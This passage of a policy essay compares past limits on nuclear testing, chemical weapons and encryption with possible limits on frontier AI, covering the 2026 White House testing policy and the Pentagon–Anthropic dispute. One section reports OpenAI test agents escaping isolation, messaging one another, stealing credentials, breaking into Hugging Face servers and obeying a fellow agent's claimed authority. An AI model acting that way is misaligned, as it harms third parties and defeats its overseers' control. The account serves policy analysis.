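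The people responsible for the weapons have shown less interest in resuming tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the warheads, and Strategic Command, which would fire them, both reaffirmed that there was no technical or military reason to resume, according to the Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right*. Jill Hruby, who ran Sandia and later the NNSA, said that small tests would yield some information but were not needed for Stewardship, according to AFSA, the American diplomats' association. Wright repeated in May that explosive tests were not needed, although he accepted that the president could order them for other reasons (Salem 2026, *Wright: ‘not a need for explosive testing’*).

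The halt could still end. Salem (2026) reports in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* that the NNSA, in a planning document from February 2026, aims to carry out Trump's directive before the end of 2028, and that Yeaw was still arguing for preparations in August. But the United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since the order. On 30 September the NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect other countries' small tests (NNSA, 2026). Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that a week later the administration was discussing such visits with China. The pressure to abandon the limit has come from the president and the diplomats, and the institutions that fought it in 1992 are now among the reasons it has held.

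### How nuclear tests differ from AI

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and instruments in other countries can pick up the vibrations, so senators who voted for the halt could expect to learn if Russia broke its own. A country can make a small blast harder to detect by setting it off in a large cavity. American officials accuse China of doing this in 2020, but they also say that a station in the international monitoring network recorded the event, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. Training an AI model sends out no comparable signal, so a rival's promise to stop would be harder to check from abroad.

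The government also owned the warheads, the laboratories and the test site, and it was the only possible customer for the tests, so Congress could stop them by refusing to pay. AI developers spend private money and have millions of customers. Congress would have to regulate them, and they could challenge the rules in court. Compensation would also cost more. Stewardship's $4.5 billion in 1999 is worth roughly $9 billion today, and Alphabet alone planned to invest about twenty times that in 2026.

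1992 was an unusually good time to halt nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia and France had already stopped testing. The United States had no new warheads in design or production, so Congress was asking the military to give up improvements it had not planned. Conditions for restraining AI would be equally favourable if Chinese developers had already stopped training larger models and the Pentagon had no plans to buy the next one.

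## Chemicals and encryption: limits on civilian industries

American chemical and software companies in the 1990s sold mostly to civilians, as AI developers do today. Both industries faced limits that the government justified on national security grounds. Chemical companies supported a treaty that let foreign inspectors into their plants, but software companies fought controls on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it.

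### Why chemical makers accepted inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans countries from making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons and, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, provides for inspections to check compliance. President George H. W. Bush signed it in January 1993. It was due to take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States had joined.

Inspectors visit civilian plants because some chemicals used in medicines and pesticides can also be used in weapons. The rules are looser for chemicals with wider commercial use. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the record of a 15 April hearing, includes estimates from Senator Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat. Only 11 American facilities would face the strictest rules, which cover weapons agents and their immediate ingredients. Fewer than 35 handled enough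 Schedule 2 chemicals, direct ingredients with limited commercial use, to be covered, and about 100 dealt in large amounts of more common ones. Up to 1,800 other companies made ordinary organic chemicals in bulk and would have to file reports on a form that the Commerce Department had cut to three pages. The department expected about 40 routine inspections of commercial plants a year.

The manufacturers had helped to write these rules. The Chemical Manufacturers Association joined the drafting sessions and tested the inspection procedures. Its members held more than 90 percent of national capacity for basic chemicals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*. Companies won the right to help negotiate, plant by plant, what inspectors could see on routine visits, and inspectors who disclosed secrets would be personally liable. In 1989 Will Carpenter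 of Monsanto, who led much of the industry's work on the treaty, had warned that it would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". By 1997 the association's president, Fred Webber, said the final text had dealt with the problem.

The companies also expected to lose trade if the United States stayed out of the treaty, which puts pressure on countries that refuse to join by restricting its members' trade with them in Schedule 2 chemicals. The association first said this restriction would endanger $600 million a year in American exports. In March 1997 it lowered its upper estimate to $227 million, and a month later Webber told the hearing that the right figure was $500 million to $600 million, counting imports as well as exports. Jesse Helms, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that a single pesticide made up more than half of that amount and went mostly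 to countries that had not ratified the treaty either, and Webber had no answer ready. Even the original $600 million was only about 1 percent of the industry's exports, so fear of losing trade cannot fully explain the industry's support for the treaty.

A better explanation is that the treaty required more of foreign competitors than of American firms. Webber said American companies already faced the toughest export controls in the world, and that the treaty "simply forces other nations to do what we are already doing". The companies made no chemical weapons, so they had no product to give up. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested a worse motive, that they hoped to sell dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber called such charges shameful. According to the Acronym Institute, the Senate later attached a condition stating that nothing in the treaty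 weakened American export controls.

### The Senate vote of 1997

The Pentagon had little to lose from the Chemical Weapons Convention. President Nixon had kept the chemical arsenal in 1969, but by 1997 federal law required the government to destroy it with or without a treaty, as opponents of ratification acknowledged in the Congressional Record. Military leaders joined President Clinton at the White House to endorse the treaty, The Independent reported. The armed forces wanted to keep using tear gas, and an assurance on that point helped bring the treaty to a vote, according to The Spokesman-Review.

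Some defence plants had more to lose from the treaty. Kathleen Bailey of the Livermore weapons laboratory told the hearing that in a mock inspection of a rocket-propellant factory, samples taken outside the building had revealed classified information about the fuel. Yet none of the business witnesses who opposed the treaty that day represented a weapons maker.

The resistance came mainly from conservative Republicans. Helms had blocked a vote for months, and Jon Kyl of Arizona helped him lead the opposition on the floor. Four former defence secretaries also urged the Senate to reject the treaty. One of them, Donald Rumsfeld, argued that large companies' ability to cope with regulation serves as "a sort of barrier to entry" against smaller ones. Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm, did fear that inspectors would learn how it made its products. But another witness against the treaty ran a pipe company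 that it would not affect, and a trade group of 260 mostly small chemical makers supported ratification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*. Bailey read out a worried letter from the president of Sterling Chemicals, a day after the company's vice-chairman had signed the association's letter in favour.

On the day of the vote, 24 April, Clinton promised the Republican leader, Trent Lott, that he would withdraw from the treaty if it spread chemical weapons. Lott then announced his support. The treaty needed 67 votes, and the Senate approved it by 74 to 26, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51*. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51* shows that all 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted for it. The limit has lasted, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023.

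Two years later, only four Republicans voted for the nuclear test ban. As with the chemical treaty, the Pentagon's serving leaders supported it and Helms and Kyl opposed it. But a large exporting industry, with about 1.1 million employees, had lobbied for the chemical treaty, and the test ban had no comparable industry support. The industry probably won some Republican votes for the chemical treaty, but it is hard to say how many because Clinton was impeached between the two votes.

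### The Clipper chip

Governments had strong encryption almost to themselves until the 1970s, when academics published methods that anyone could use. By the early 1990s, companies were building these methods into ordinary software. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the Pentagon, expected to collect less intelligence as a result, and the FBI feared that criminals would use encryption to make its wiretaps useless.

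In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, a government-designed chip for telephones called Clipper. According to *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from a think tank that favours strong encryption, the chip scrambled calls with a secret NSA method that was stronger than most commercial ones. Under an arrangement known as key escrow, the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, with two agencies each holding half so that neither could listen in alone. Every scrambled call also carried data that helped investigators with legal authority recover the key and decode the conversation.

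Nobody had to use the chip, but the government planned to buy enough of them to make it the standard. Of the 320 public comments it received, two were favourable. Privacy groups objected to giving the state a copy of everyone's keys, and companies worried about their sales. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could disable the government's access and keep the encryption. The chip's prospects never recovered, and the administration turned to software whose keys private companies would hold on the government's behalf.

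### The export rules

The government had more power over exports. Until late 1996 it classed encryption as a munition, and companies could rarely get permission to export products with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so trying every value of a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long. Many firms could not afford to make two versions of a product and sold the weak one at home as well. The export rules therefore also limited the encryption that Americans used, although no law restricted its use within the country.

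In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let the companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that allowed the authorities to recover keys. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on this, and more than fifty eventually joined. But less than a year later Jim Bidzos, whose encryption company RSA was a founding member, attacked key recovery in the New York Times. He recalled that some members had joined only because they did not want to refuse the government outright, while others wanted to help.

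Congress could not settle the matter. The Security and Freedom through Encryption bill, which would have freed most encryption exports from controls and prevented mandatory key escrow, eventually had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House. The committees closest to the security agencies rewrote it. In September 1997 the House Committee on National Security voted 45 to 1 to require the defence secretary's agreement to exports of stronger encryption products, according to its *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act of 1997* (1997). The NSA's deputy director had testified that the original bill would do "irreparable harm to national security". The Intelligence Committee voted to make access to keys mandatory even for products sold inside the United States. The Commerce Committee rejected both changes two weeks later, after a last-minute campaign by industry and privacy groups.

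The same thing happened to a new version of the bill in July 1999. Nextgov's *Congress targets exported encryption tech* (1999) reported that the House Armed Services Committee voted 47 to 6 to let the president ban exports of powerful encryption. None of these bills became law. The Pentagon's allies could stop Congress from lifting the export controls, much as Gordon Adams's account of the iron triangle would predict, but they could not stop the president from lifting them by regulation.

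The Clinton administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products in 1998. On 16 September 1999 it announced it would remove nearly all export limits on retail products of any key length. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the change into effect in January 2000. Companies could then sell any encryption product to private customers abroad, except in countries under sanctions.

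### Why the security agencies lost

Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed eleven people from government, industry and the privacy movement about the end of key escrow. Most thought industry's fear of losing foreign customers had mattered more than privacy campaigns, court cases or Blaze's discovery. A 1998 study estimated the losses from export controls at $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. Industry's argument became much stronger in 1997, when the European Commission rejected key escrow and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it. After that, American products with a government key would have had to compete with foreign products without one.

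Several interviewees had worked for the companies or their allies and had reason to overstate the industry's influence. But Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, also thought that the argument about foreign markets, combined with pressure from privacy groups, had ended key escrow, though he said "nobody looked too closely" at that argument. He thought companies could perhaps have left each country's keys with its own courts, but that nobody would have believed the NSA about what customers would buy. The main dissenter, Richard George, had also worked at the NSA and credited court rulings and public anger over privacy.

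The military's public position changed quickly. On 1 July 1999 Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre called the argument that foreigners could already get strong encryption "seductive, but flawed", according to the House Committee on Armed Services' *Protection of National Security and Public Safety Act* (1999). According to CIOL, he said eleven weeks later that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies "strongly support" the relaxation, because the armed forces used the same networks as everyone else and needed protection too. That need was real, but it had also existed in July. More likely, the White House had made its decision and the Pentagon accepted the best terms it could get.

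It did win some concessions. Exporters still had to submit products for a single review and report where they went, and Hamre said the Pentagon would recommend a veto of any bill without those conditions, according to RCR Wireless. The ACLU's *Clinton Administration Relaxes Encryption Rules* noted that the administration also asked for $80 million for an FBI technical centre. A British intelligence document from 2010, which Edward Snowden later leaked, described a decade of aggressive NSA work to break common internet encryption. Jarvis and Martin think losing the public argument may have led the agency to invest more in secret methods.

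### Would AI developers behave like either industry?

The two industries' choices suggest that companies accept a limit that also binds their foreign rivals and keeps markets open to them, but fight one that sends customers abroad. Encryption fits this pattern less well than chemicals. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed on common limits for encryption. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000), the agreement freed mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits from the controls. American companies kept fighting the controls on stronger products. Some of their competitors were in Israel, which did not belong to the group, so a limit that bound only some of their rivals was evidently not enough for them.

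A purely domestic restraint on AI would resemble the encryption controls because it would bind American developers but not Chinese ones. That should lead all the American companies to oppose it, yet the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI asked for a slowdown in 2026, while Meta paid for advertisements against regulation. Rumsfeld's point about barriers to entry may explain part of the split, since a company in the lead can gain from a rule that holds back its domestic rivals. This could explain Anthropic's position, but it is less convincing for companies that are behind. Some executives may simply believe the technology is dangerous.

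The developers' support may also be weaker than the chemical industry's was. Chemical makers had spent some twenty years working on their treaty and knew exactly what it would require. The treaty put a small part of their business under inspection, whereas a cap on training would delay the AI developers' next main product. Joining the key-recovery alliance did not show that a company was committed to the policy, and similarly, an AI executive who endorses a slowdown in principle has not yet had to accept a particular rule.

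However, foreign companies could replace American encryption more easily than they could replace American frontier models. One programmer, Philip Zimmermann, wrote a strong encryption program that spread around the world after he released it in 1991. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, whose export the United States already restricts. The claim that customers will go abroad is therefore weaker for AI, though Baker's recollection suggests that policymakers in Washington can accept it without examining it closely.

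Encryption also shows that the military-industrial complex does not always oppose limits on technology. The NSA and the Pentagon wanted limits on civilian encryption because they weakened other people's codes but not their own. The agencies might likewise accept a licence that kept the most capable AI models from the public but still let them use those models, and oppose a cap that slowed everyone.

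A nearly united industry, backed by privacy groups, defeated the security agencies, but lifting the encryption controls still took almost seven years from the Clipper proposal. Campaigners for a limit on AI would have to create a new rule rather than remove an old one, and only part of the industry supports them. Baker thought privacy groups were far less formidable without Silicon Valley.

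## Rivalry with China and the security case for limits

American software companies beat the encryption controls by arguing that foreign competitors would take their customers. Opponents of a limit on AI make a graver argument, that a limit would give China a military advantage. Legislators who believe this may reject a limit even if no contractor lobbies them. But security fears can also lead officials to support limits, and in 2026 they led the Trump administration to hold back several frontier models.

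### The argument against slowing alone

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In its 2021 report, quoted in Responsible Statecraft, the commission warned that without action the United States "will likely lose its leadership position in AI to China" within a decade. It also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because nobody could verify compliance. The commission's chairman, Eric Schmidt, had run Google, and in 2023 he founded a company to develop attack drones for Ukraine. Another member, Andy Jassy, ran Amazon's cloud business. Both worked in industries that would gain if the government bought more AI, though that does not make the warning wrong.

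As an argument against a domestic limit, the case has four premises:

1. The limit would slow American developers.
2. Chinese developers would not slow down.
3. A lead in AI gives a country a military advantage.
4. Neither country could check that the other was keeping an agreement to slow.

A cap on training would slow American developers, but a licensing system might not. Supporters of licensing can argue that a company could train its next model while officials tested the last one, so development need not slow at all. Opponents can reply that sales fund training, so a company that releases each model three months late has less money for the next.

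Chinese developers might slow a little if American ones did, because they partly depend on American work. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's models, which means training its own model on their answers, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If American models stopped improving, Moonshot would have less to copy. But a company that has caught up by copying can then continue on its own. Even Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause might last only around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

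The military value of a short lead is open to doubt. The 2021 commission itself complained that the government "still operates at human speed, not machine speed", and a lead of a few months gains the Pentagon little if it takes years to put a model to use. Hacking is the main exception, since an intelligence agency can use a better model almost as soon as it gets one. In July the US Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its British counterpart examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of these flaws into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 turned none. A lead of a few months can evidently matter a great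 deal in hacking.

Supporters of an agreement have a detailed plan for verifying it. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them, so inspectors could track the chips. Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Better algorithms let developers get more from the same number of operations, so the plan also restricts some research, but a research team is much easier to hide than a data centre. Scher and colleagues accept that new methods could weaken their agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

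*The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece, argues that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a bad precedent because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since it took effect, and because American promises of protection did more than the treaty to stop allies from building their own. But in 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, so an imperfect treaty, backed by other pressure, may have been worth having.

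Together, the four premises make a good case against the United States halting AI development indefinitely while China continues. They make a much weaker case against a pause shorter than the American lead, and a weaker one still against a limit that lapses if China does not match it.

### The race as a game

A simple game shows why people who agree about China can still disagree about slowing down. Suppose the United States and China each choose to race or to slow. A country gains 4 points by getting ahead and loses 6 by falling behind. For each country that races, both countries also lose *d* points, because the racing country's models might escape control or fall into the wrong hands.

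If both slow, each gets 0. If one races alone, it gets 4 − *d* and the other gets −6 − *d*. If both race, neither gets ahead and each gets −2*d*. The table gives the results for a small danger and a large one.

| What the countries do | Small danger (*d* = 1) | Large danger (*d* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 0 each | 0 each |
| One races, the other slows | 3 for the racer, −7 for the other | −1 for the racer, −11 for the other |
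| Both race | −2 each | −10 each |

When the danger is small, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing yields 3 instead of 0 if the rival slows, and −2 instead of −7 if the rival races. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries race and get −2, although each would get 0 if both slowed.

When the danger is large, each country prefers to slow if the other does, because racing alone would bring it −1 instead of 0. It still prefers to race if its rival races, since −10 is better than −11. A country starts to prefer slowing alongside its rival when *d* passes 4, the value of getting ahead. If *d* rose above 6, the cost of falling behind, a country would do best to slow even if its rival raced.

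In the large-danger case, the United States needs some confidence that China will slow. Let *p* be the probability that it does. The average payoff is then −11(1 − *p*) for slowing and −*p* − 10(1 − *p*) for racing, so slowing is better when *p* is more than one half. Imperfect inspections would be enough if they made Chinese compliance more likely than not. In the small-danger case, confidence alone would not make slowing worthwhile, because a country that trusted its rival to slow would still gain by racing. An agreement would need penalties large enough to cancel that gain.

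The disagreement therefore depends mainly on how likely racing is to cause a disaster that hurts both countries, what a lead of several months is worth, and how quickly each side would catch the other cheating. The case for limits also requires both governments to believe the danger is large. If only American leaders do, China will race and the United States should race too. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that both countries had expressed concern about the risks. Expressing concern is easy, though, and neither had given up anything to reduce those risks.

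The game treats each country as a single player and so leaves out who within the country decides. A contractor or a military command may gain more from a lead than the country does, while bearing only a small share of the danger. It could then see a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever China does, even though the country would do better to slow down if China did. The military-industrial complex could distort the decision in this way without anyone in it being dishonest.

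### How far behind is China?

If Chinese developers keep up their pace, every month of an American pause takes about a month off the American lead. The lead would survive a six-month pause only if it were longer than about six months, and some published estimates are higher than that while others are lower.

CAISI (2026) found in May that DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private results are probably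 a better guide to new work. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern in open-weight models, which anyone can download. They were 8 to 10 months behind the best closed models on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones.

Kimi K3 made the gap look smaller in July. It beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. The hacking tests suggest a much larger gap. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and the best American models completed 28.5.

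Several other estimates are around four months. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at four months, whatever country they come from. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gives the same figure for Chinese models. According to The Decoder, the British institute had estimated four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 percent, which can't be converted into months.

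Most of these organisations have some stake in how wide the gap between American and Chinese models appears. DeepSeek sells its models, and China Daily is a state newspaper. Mozilla promotes open software, and Epoch AI has taken money from OpenAI to build a mathematics test. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls, and a wide gap suggests that the controls work. CAISI did at least choose its tests before it knew the results. In Washington, a narrow gap helps companies that want lighter rules and officials who want larger budgets. There are therefore reasons both to overstate the gap and to understate it.

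By the autumn of 2026, the best Chinese models appear to have been four to eight months behind the best American ones in most respects, and further behind in hacking. The true gap may be wider, since the tests behind this estimate mostly compare released models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that American companies keep some of their strongest models private, while most Chinese laboratories publish theirs.

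The United States can also try to widen the gap. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. In June, Schneider (2026) relayed a complaint in *Emergency Pod* that the administration had also left loopholes that could let the chips themselves reach China. Closing both routes would slow Chinese developers, but by how much is uncertain.

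Suppose that a Chinese company without rented chips needed a year between major models instead of six months. Its best model would then be up to six months older than it would otherwise have been. The effect would be smaller if the company found other chips. A wider lead would make a pause less risky, but it would also be an advantage that officials might not want to give up.

### The White House turns to limits

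Trump's second administration began by removing rules on AI. Its approach changed after Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Westword reported that the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to let more organisations use Mythos. In early May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and the government renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

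Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May that would have made such testing more regular, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it began. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry fear that voluntary reviews would become a licensing system and give China the lead. Trump said he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among the officials who wanted the order signed. The people who delayed this mild measure came from the technology industry, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the Pentagon or its contractors opposed it.

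Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. The draft allowed up to 90 days for review before release, and the final order cut this to 30. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) calls the order narrower than the draft, but Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) found the two texts nearly identical. The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a test of hacking skill and decide how strong a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to show such models to the government early. Under the draft, the NSA would have led the classified testing. So the order gave part of the military-industrial complex some influence over which models the government would examine.

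The government soon went beyond voluntary reviews. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone. Mondaq's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* calls the ban the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Garekar notes that the government relied on export law because it had no AI safety law. According to Schneider, officials apparently acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and after a call from Jassy, who runs Amazon.

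In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the method revealed only minor flaws, which other companies' models could also find. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law.

The ban lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted it after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing it. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. So for part of June, officials were restricting the newest models of both leading developers without a new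 act of Congress.

Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what it contained or who had seen it. Three days later officials discussed it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally favours light regulation, said in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The secrecy also keeps outsiders from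 knowing whether the military gets special access to the models under review.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The framework covers models that are about to go on sale, but the most alarming incident of the summer involved one that OpenAI never intended to release. In July, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with many of its usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains what happened.

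The agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves, were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But they could reach a service that supplied software packages, and they used it to message each other and get online. Many were stuck on problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so they went looking for the answers. On 10 July one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face passwords or access keys. The next day agents used two previously unknown flaws to run their own code on the company's servers, and later copied private test data. Some agents refused to take part. Others objected at first but went ahead when another agent told them to, as if it had the authority to give permission.

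OpenAI missed several chances to stop them. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using the message board. On 27 June an alarm led staff to the same activity, but they let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company began to stop the tests only on 19 July, after agents had gained control of part of its own network. It then paused some training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

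OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It is evidence that *d* in the game is larger than people had thought, since a developer lost control of its agents and a second company suffered. It is less clear that slowing down is the remedy. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its monitoring system would have raised the alarm over a day before the break-in if it had been running. Critics of a slowdown can argue that OpenAI needed better precautions, not less capable models. But the company had those precautions and did not use them, and competition is one reason a developer might leave such gaps.

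### Would the government also restrict development?

A limit on release lets a security agency keep using a powerful tool while denying it to enemies, but a limit on development would also deny the agency its next tool. The NSA's position on encryption followed the same logic. In June, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The nuclear precedent is not encouraging for anyone who wants a cap on training, because the United States worked hard to stop other countries from getting the bomb while it built thousands for itself.

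The June order makes the distinction explicit in a clause quoted in the law firm Wiley's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, which states that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licences for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department blocked two models under a different law, so the clause would not necessarily protect training either. Still, officials who wanted to stop a training run would need a legal basis other than export law, which governs who gets access to a technology and not whether a company may create it.

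Another accident like the break-in at Hugging Face, which a review 30 days before release could not have prevented, could push the government further. So could the spread of Chinese open models. If a Chinese laboratory publishes an equally capable model four months after an American one appears, holding back the American model for longer than that protects nobody. The British institute warns that open models with hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". An American agency cannot recall a Chinese model once people have downloaded it. It could prevent one from appearing only by denying its developer chips or by reaching an agreement with China, which would be unlikely to agree to limits that did not also bind American developers.

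Officials could also respond by racing harder. The Washington Free Beacon argues for this, saying that Chinese hackers have already used an open model against Taiwanese government websites and that no sane leader would now give up advanced tools for defence. Security agencies are likely to find that persuasive as long as they fear a foreign attack more than an accident in an American laboratory. They would then support limits on who may use a model but oppose limits on its capabilities. After the July break-in, OpenAI said the hold on its largest training run was its own decision, and the government has not publicly ordered any developer to stop training.

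## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In June 2026 the government restricted two of Anthropic's models because it thought they were too dangerous to release. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had punished the company for restricting what the military could do with its models. The punishment is the clearest recent case of the Pentagon acting against a limit on AI, though the limit was only a clause in one company's contracts.

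### Two limits and one demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it was the first frontier model on the government's most restricted classified networks. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic set looser rules for the military than for the public, allowing it to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. It prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic could not enforce these limits because it could not see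 what the military asked Claude to do.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, and it told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would do little to protect Americans. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough. Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January then required every department contract for AI to include similar wording on lawful use.

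Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, exchanged draft clauses for three months. On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were understandable, but gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might treat it as indispensable rather than dangerous and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

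Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies like the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

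### What the designation does

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier that might tamper with its computer systems. The Pentagon used two laws. The first, part of the defence bill for fiscal 2011, covers national-security systems, such as those that control weapons. It concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. Under either law, Hegseth had to find that the exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

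The laws let the Pentagon stop buying from Anthropic and keep the company out of subcontracts on military work. They do not let it impose the wider ban Hegseth had announced, which forbade contractors to do any business with Anthropic. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national-security system. The government later conceded that no law supported the wider ban.

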